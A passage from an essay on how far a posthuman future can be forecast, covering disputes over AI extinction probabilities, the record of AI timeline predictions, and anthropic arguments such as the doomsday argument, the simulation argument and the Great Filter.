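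Forecasters can reason from past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no past case similar enough. Forecasters can't infer from the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They can also deduce a probability from a reliable model, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. No such model exists for technology and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize attempts to build one by assuming that AGI would need about as much computation as a brain, and that assumption now looks even weaker.

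That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other and still disagreed. The median expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

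A good track record wouldn't settle who is right about a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

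They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to justify the restrictions to them, and a number that nobody can explain is not a justification. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

Their argument applies only in part to a posthuman future. The problem with tiny probabilities mostly disappears, because few estimates are anywhere near one in a million. The lack of similar cases and the long wait for an answer remain problems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because these arrive often enough to test the forecasters. Forecasts of the early steps towards a posthuman future, such as AI that can do a certain kind of work, can therefore have a fairly solid basis. There is hardly any basis for forecasting the later steps, such as whether civilization survives superintelligence and what people then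 do with it.

Even milestones need careful definitions. A forecasting site put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

The main reply is that nobody can avoid relying on such probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and one of their readers objected that this is itself a claim about unprecedented events. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch without large statistical trials to support them. Experts' rough judgements were all anyone had, and launching was a decision too. Anyone who has to act must weigh such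 judgements, though this doesn't make them accurate.

Bostrom takes the middle position that predictability is a matter of degree. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, two scholars of science policy, had argued that society can prepare for the future without accurate prediction, through healthy institutions and a capacity to learn from experience. Bostrom replies that learning from experience helps only if past lessons will still apply, which is a prediction. He also sets a low standard for predictability, counting the future as somewhat predictable if we can rule out even one scenario or have grounds to call one set of credences less reasonable than another.

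By that standard, a posthuman future is somewhat predictable. Assigning it a probability of one in a billion would require near-certainty that every route to it will fail, and nobody has grounds for that. But the standard doesn't help anyone choose between 30 and 60 percent.

### Ranges and single numbers

Some people prefer to give a range, since the evidence can't support an exact figure. Nielsen does this when he asks what a reasonable person could defend. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

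A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone could reasonably give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a coin that landed heads in about half of ten thousand tosses and to an unfamiliar coin that may be biased either way. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the estimate for the first coin but change it a lot for the second. Alexander replies that a probability isn't supposed to measure knowledge, and that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask.

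Davidson's framework sets the starting probability separately from how fast it changes, so two people can start with the same estimate and later disagree widely. Suppose both give AGI a 1 percent chance in the first year of research, and fifty years then pass without it. The one who held that estimate very firmly might lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 105, while the one who held it very loosely might lower it to 1 in 600.

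A range may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if civilization is posthuman by 2100. If we ignore the long wait for the payout, someone with a credence of 29 percent should refuse the ticket and someone with 46 percent should buy it. Someone whose range is 10 to 50 percent can't decide without a further rule. Averaging the range produces a single number again, and always assuming the worst value makes the decision depend on the most extreme opinion. The ends of a range are also no easier to justify than a number in the middle. For example, it is hard to say why Davidson's range should be 1 to 18 percent rather than 0.5 to 25 percent.

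A forecaster can give both a best estimate and a range. If one choice is best across the whole range, the exact figure doesn't matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of that kind. They add that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked them whether it shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

### The forecasters' record

Most early forecasts of advanced AI included dates, and the earliest of those dates have passed. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted each other.

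Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. They did not exist by 2023. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by his other forecast, that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. As of late 2026, serious forecasters think superhuman AI could still arrive by 2030.

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to score because he made so many. By his own count, 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were correct, or 127 of 147 on a longer list. *Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that he can't claim an accuracy above 50 percent. One group of graders called 30 percent of the predictions true and 57 percent false. Even 30 percent is well above chance, since most of the predictions were specific claims about technology that could have been wrong in many ways. Thirty-four volunteers judged about half of his predictions for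 2019 to be plainly false. In 2010, many neuroscientists apparently found his forecast of human-level AI by 2030 overoptimistic, but it now looks much more plausible.

Chalmers was more cautious. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. His forecast hasn't been proven wrong, but many people who study the subject would no longer be surprised by human-level AI before 2040.

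This record may make forecasters look more overoptimistic than they are. A prediction that AI will arrive by 2000 can be proved wrong in 2000, but a prediction that it won't arrive before 2100 can be proved wrong only if AI arrives sooner, so forecasts that put AI too late can't have been proved wrong yet. Short-term forecasts are a fairer test because they can be shown to be either too early or too late.

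The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many short-term forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. The scenario expected the best score on a standard programming test to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion. Most of the events the scenario described were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading a scenario they had both worked on, but they published their reasons for each grade.

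Their results also contain an example of the kind of error that Ord and his co-authors warned about, a mistake in the graph of coding abilities that came with the scenario. Actual progress was 66 percent as fast as that graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as in a central run of the model itself.

The next error was in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. In their August model, this speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance. They looked for the reason the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

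An event with a 4 percent chance should happen one time in 25, so one surprise doesn't prove a model wrong, but it should reduce confidence in it. Suppose someone was 80 percent sure of the model and thought that, if it was wrong, the speed-up had a 30 percent chance. After seeing it, that person should be only

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35,

or 35 percent sure of the model. The fall should be smaller if METR may have measured wrongly. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.24 instead of 1.7.

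Because forecasters have expected AI both too early and too late, forecasts should cover a wider spread of dates. Adding some years to every date would make sense if the forecasters had always expected AI too early. Suppose someone's middle estimate for AGI is 2040, fourteen years away. If a typical error is 25 percent of the waiting time, there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that AGI arrives in half that time, by 2033. If a typical error is a factor of two, that chance is 16 percent, and there is another 16 percent chance that AGI takes until after 2054. A forecaster whose typical error is a factor of two should therefore take both an early arrival and a long delay seriously, even with the same middle estimate of 2040.

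These errors mostly concern when AI will reach some level of ability. They are a reason to distrust narrow forecasts for 2035 but have little bearing on whether civilization would survive superintelligence or want a posthuman life, because forecasts about those questions can't be checked yet.

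## Does humanity's place in time change the odds?

Some philosophers and physicists have tried to judge humanity's prospects from its apparent position, early in history and alone in the galaxy, without examining any technology. They ask which futures would make that position unsurprising.

### The doomsday argument

About 108 billion humans have been born so far, according to the online entry *Doomsday Argument*, so a baby born today has a birth rank of roughly 100 billion. Suppose only two futures are possible. In one, 200 billion humans will ever live. In the other, 200 trillion will, perhaps because people settle other planets. Someone who ignores birth rank considers the two equally likely.

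Now apply the self-sampling assumption. If people reason as though they were drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live, the chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. The odds therefore become

(1 / 200 billion) / (1 / 200 trillion) = 1,000 to 1

in favour of the smaller total.

The argument's result depends on the probability you start with. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) gives an example in which someone's credence in the smaller total number of humans rises from 5 percent to about 98 percent. If that person had started at 1 in 1,000, they would end at about even odds. The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the argument, and John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print.

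The argument depends on the number of births, not years, so it weighs less against some posthuman futures than others. If 12 billion people live for 80 years each, the next 100 billion births take about 670 years. If they live for 500 years each, the same births take more than 4,000 years, and lifespans meet Bostrom's threshold throughout. Even a population of a trillion remains plausible, because the argument favors a total of 200 billion births over a total of one trillion by only 5 to 1. The argument is strongest against a civilization that fills the galaxy.

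The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a simpler version that needs no starting probabilities. If people observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 percent chance that it will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it fell twenty years later, well within the range. Applied to humanity, the method gives a chance of about one in a billion that people will colonize the galaxy. But a forecaster can't ignore other evidence. Bostrom gives the example of a terrorist who has explosives in his truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist should not expect Stonehenge to last for centuries because it has already lasted for millennia.

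### How the starting probabilities matter

Considering only two possible totals is a drastic simplification. Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* considers someone who initially gives every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ the same probability. Learning their birth rank still makes each small total more likely than each large one, but there are vastly more large totals. If their rank is 100 billion, the chance that the final total is below 100 trillion is only about 3 percent.

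A different starting point gives a more pessimistic answer. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a woman born in Wales who doesn't know how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts out considering every Welsh share of the two populations equally likely, taking her own birthplace into account should raise her credence that Wales has the larger population from 50 to 75 percent. By the same calculation, someone who starts out considering every value equally likely for the share of humans already born should go from 50 to 75 percent confidence that more than half of all humans have been born. But this starting point gives totals above 200 trillion humans only a 0.05 percent chance before the argument is applied.

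People also have much more evidence to go on than their birth rank. Schwarz compares humanity to a colony of bacteria that has doubled every hour for days. Anyone would expect the colony to keep growing for at least a while, and the same kind of evidence favours a larger total number of humans. It is hard to say what all such evidence supports overall.

To set these complications aside, Schwarz describes a device that will kill everyone if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee that humanity survives among the planets for millions of years if it is odd. The two seem equally likely. Yet by the doomsday argument the digit is almost certainly even, because otherwise we would be extraordinarily early humans. Most people would conclude that something has gone wrong, since when we were born can't be evidence about a constant of physics.

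### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with many observers, exactly cancels the doomsday shift. A future with 200 trillion people gives a person a thousand times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion, so existing at all multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favour of the larger total. Having an early birth rank then shifts the odds back by the same factor. They return to even, and the risk of extinction is whatever the ordinary evidence suggests.

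Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends the assumption with a thought experiment. A scientist tosses a coin, then puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. If the scientist drew the subjects at random from a huge pool, you were a hundred times more likely to be picked after tails. This offsets the evidence from your low room number, so the probability of heads is one half. If the scientist had promised to include you whatever happened, nothing offsets that evidence, and the probability of heads is 99 percent. The doomsday argument requires a similar guarantee that each of us would exist, and Olum sees no reason to think there was one.

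Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher illustrates a problem with the assumption. Physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because the philosopher's own existence already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one. Olum partly accepts this, but suggests that a theory may deserve less initial credence in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. That would cancel the trillion-to-one advantage. But a similar discount on large human futures would bring back the doomsday shift, so a defender of this reply has to explain why the discount should apply only to universes.

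### Would posthumans be observers like us?

The doomsday argument also depends on which class people imagine themselves drawn from. Olum shows how odd this is by changing the coin toss so that heads creates ten humans and tails creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. A human in one of the first ten rooms should be almost sure of heads if chimpanzees belong to the class, but should consider heads and tails equally likely if they don't. The answer depends on whether you could have been a chimpanzee, even though you already know you aren't one.

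Whether the doomsday argument counts against a posthuman future also depends on who belongs to our reference class. Suppose that 200 billion ordinary humans live and that trillions of uploaded or redesigned minds follow them. If those minds belong to our class, we are unusually early and the argument counts against this future. If they don't, our position is ordinary and the argument doesn't count against it. In that case, as Bostrom notes, the argument shows only that the posthuman transition will probably come before vastly more humans have lived. It would favour an early posthuman future over a long human one with many more people.

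In a 2015 essay for Edge, the physicist Raphael Bousso takes the broader view that people should expect to be typical among all intelligent beings on Earth, including artificial ones. If so, humans are very unlikely to last for many millions of years, and a much larger or longer-lived civilization of machines is very unlikely to replace them. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. A question about how many machine minds there will be therefore needs a class that includes them. People can reasonably disagree about whether to ask that question or one about humans alone.

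### The simulation argument

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) uses a weaker assumption to reach a different kind of conclusion. It defines "posthuman" more strictly than *The Future of Humanity* does. A civilization must have most of the technology that can be shown to be possible given physical laws and limits on material and energy, so 500-year lives alone would not qualify it.

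Such a civilization could run "ancestor simulations", which are simulated histories in which every person has a simulated brain. Bostrom estimates that simulating all human minds so far would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate all of human history in one second with no more than about a millionth of its capacity. The argument assumes that simulated brains would be conscious if the simulation were detailed enough, which many philosophers accept but some deny.

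Let f be the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each posthuman civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as an original history, the share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

f × N / (f × N + 1).

If 1 percent of civilizations become posthuman and those run an average of 1,000 simulations each, f × N is 10, and the simulated share is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The table shows the share for other values.

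| Civilizations that become posthuman | Average simulations run by each | Simulated share of people like us |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.9% |

Because N could be enormous, the simulated share is close to 100 percent unless something makes f × N small. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

- Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
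- Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

This constrains what people can consistently believe, but it doesn't give the probability of a posthuman future. The last two rows of the table have almost the same simulated share, although nearly every civilization becomes posthuman in one and almost none does in the other. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people divide their credence roughly evenly among the three claims. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he says only that each deserves some non-negligible probability, and that many people who find one of them obvious are overconfident.

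If our civilization came close to technological maturity without meeting any clear danger, the first of the three claims would become less likely and the other two more likely. Suppose someone treated the claims as the only possibilities, gave each a probability of one third, and then lowered the first to 10 percent because of such progress. If nothing favoured either of the others, they would rise to 45 percent each. Evidence that a posthuman future is nearer would therefore also make it more likely that we are simulated.

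### Which observer are you?

If 91 percent of people like us are simulated, you need a further principle to conclude that you are 91 percent likely to be simulated. Bostrom illustrates it with a genetic sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 91 percent of people carry the sequence and you haven't been tested, you should be 91 percent sure that you carry it. He stresses that this principle is weaker than the doomsday argument's assumption, which requires people to reason as if they could have been born at any time even though they know when they were born, whereas nobody knows whether they are simulated.

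In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that reason requires even this. A person's genes result from a physical process that could have gone differently, and a credence about them can reflect that process. But suppose all the facts about a world are settled, including how many exact copies of your mind it contains. No process determined which copy you are, so your credence about that has no process to reflect. Bostrom points out that if everyone bets on being simulated in a world where most people are, most will win. Adlam argues that the betting odds in arguments of this kind merely express a goal, such as having as many winners as possible, and that someone with another goal could bet differently.

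Adlam's strict argument applies only to observers whose experiences are identical, and most simulated people would not be copies of anyone in particular. Still, if she is right, Bostrom's formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated, but no one is obliged to treat that fraction as the probability that they themselves are simulated.

Physical evidence might show whether we live in a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, includes "glitches" and rounding errors in physical laws among the possible signs. Bostrom doubts that anyone would find them, because advanced simulators could hide an error or edit the memory of anyone who noticed it.

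### What a simulation would mean for a posthuman future

Prinz used the simulation argument to suggest that our simulators would destroy us before we could threaten them, and Chalmers replied that they wouldn't be watching most simulations. A better reason to worry, found in Bostrom's papers, is that a simulated civilization that became posthuman would need huge amounts of computing power, especially if it ran simulations of its own. A program could stop any simulation that exceeded a set limit, so nobody would have to watch for this. Bostrom adds that the simulators could instead limit the civilization's computing or move its inhabitants elsewhere.

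How likely someone thinks a posthuman future is therefore depends on what they think simulators would allow. Suppose a person gives each of Bostrom's claims a one-third chance, again treating them as the only possibilities, and puts the chance of a posthuman future at practically zero under the first and 60 percent under the second. If simulators always stop civilizations before they become posthuman, the overall chance is 20 percent. If simulators never interfere and the chance is also 60 percent in a simulation, the overall chance is 40 percent. Nobody has evidence about how simulators behave, so the argument can't narrow this range.

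### An apparently empty galaxy

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, but astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, estimates that a civilization with spacecraft no faster than existing ones could cross the galaxy in about 1.4 billion years, so there has been enough time for one to do it.

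The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, must make the path from lifeless matter to an expanding civilization extremely hard to complete. The path includes the origin of life, complex cells, animals with many cells, tool use and expansion into space. If the filter is an early step, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it lies between our present stage and expansion, almost every civilization like ours fails, and ours probably will too. Finding simple life that arose independently on Mars would therefore be bad news, because it would remove one of the early candidates.

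The more surprising the silence is, the worse a sign it is. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord recalculated the chance of an empty galaxy, using a method Bates later applied to AI risk. In one illustration, they multiplied nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The average for each factor is 0.1, so the averages multiply to one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, that predicts about a hundred civilizations and makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But when they drew the factors at random, about a fifth of the simulated galaxies were empty. Using the real range of scientific opinion, they found a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

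A made-up example shows how this affects the filter. It has three possibilities: civilizations like ours hardly ever arise, they often arise but never expand, or they often arise and often expand. Our own chance of expanding is zero in the second case and 60 percent in the others. We can rule out the third because we see no sign of other civilizations.

| Starting credence: rare / never expand / often expand | Our chance of expanding, before considering the silence | Afterwards |
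|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 42% | 30% |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 57% | 57% |

The lack of any sign of other civilizations should make people who expected a crowded galaxy more pessimistic about the future, but it is almost no evidence about the future for those who already thought civilizations were rare, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's results suggest they may be.

The self-indication assumption undermines this reassurance. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers, pointed out in 2010 that the assumption favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, and in a silent galaxy these are worlds where civilizations fail after reaching it. If there are a million times as many observers like us when civilizations are common, even the person in the second row should be more than 50,000 to 1 confident that civilizations never expand. The assumption therefore counters the doomsday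 argument but gives another reason to expect humanity to fail, at least for anyone who accepts the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning.

A late filter wouldn't rule out every posthuman future. People who lived for centuries and stayed in the solar system would be posthuman in Bostrom's broad sense and invisible from other stars. A machine takeover isn't a good candidate for the filter, since the machines could also expand into space.

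### Karnofsky's argument that every view is "wild"

For years, Karnofsky was sceptical that this century might decide the future of the galaxy, mainly because that would make our time improbably important, but he came to think the alternatives are just as strange.

He thinks AI could cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which civilization could soon begin to spread through the galaxy. A more conservative estimate might be 500 years, or 100,000 years with many collapses on the way. But 100,000 years is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the age of the universe, so the two views look identical on a timeline of the galaxy. In both, we live at the very start of the period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy becomes populated.

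The sceptical alternative is that expansion will never happen. Settlements around other stars might be impossible to build or maintain, people might not want them, or aliens might prevent them. Humanity might also destroy itself without leaving any intelligent machines behind. Karnofsky puts the total chance of such possibilities above 50 percent. But he finds it extraordinary to be practically certain of them, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology or about what everyone will choose for a very long time.

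One objection is that there would be nothing "wild" about early extinction. Nearly every species that ever lived has died out, and a disaster that killed people could easily destroy the power stations and networks that advanced machines need.

That is right about the outcome, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. Suppose expansion would be possible in a thousand years. To be 99 percent sure that extinction comes first, someone would have to expect a risk of about 37 percent in each of the ten centuries, which means thinking every century about as dangerous as Martin Rees thought this one. At Leslie's rate of 30 percent every five centuries, humanity would have a 49 percent chance of surviving the thousand years.

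The doomsday argument is a more serious challenge because it turns Karnofsky's original suspicion into a calculation. If self-sampling is correct and our reference class includes our distant successors, his view and the conservative one both make us extremely early, while early extinction makes us typical, so the futures are not equally strange. Karnofsky's argument therefore works best for people who already reject the doomsday argument or think posthumans would be too different from us to belong to our reference class.

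### The burden of proof

A claim that seems too strange to believe needs strong evidence, and we can estimate how strong. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky replies that this century isn't a random one. If there are billions of years ahead, ours is among the earliest centuries, when the decisive events are more likely to happen. If someone expects a stable galactic civilization to begin within the next 100,000 years, that leaves a thousand centuries, which raises the chance for this one to about 1 in 1,000. To reach his own estimate of 15 to 30 percent, the evidence would have to be roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if the claim is true than if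 it is false. That is a lot to require, but ordinary evidence can sometimes be that strong. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, which already sets the present apart from most of the thousand.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on what one counts. Davidson's method, which counts research effort instead of centuries, gives a central estimate of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100. Moving from there to Karnofsky's two-in-three chance of AI that can automate research takes evidence that is only about eight times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong.

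Most of this burden disappears if the posthuman future has no deadline, because no particular century has to be special. Someone who predicts that civilization will become posthuman within the next 100,000 years has to defend a claim about technology and survival, as does someone who predicts that it never will.
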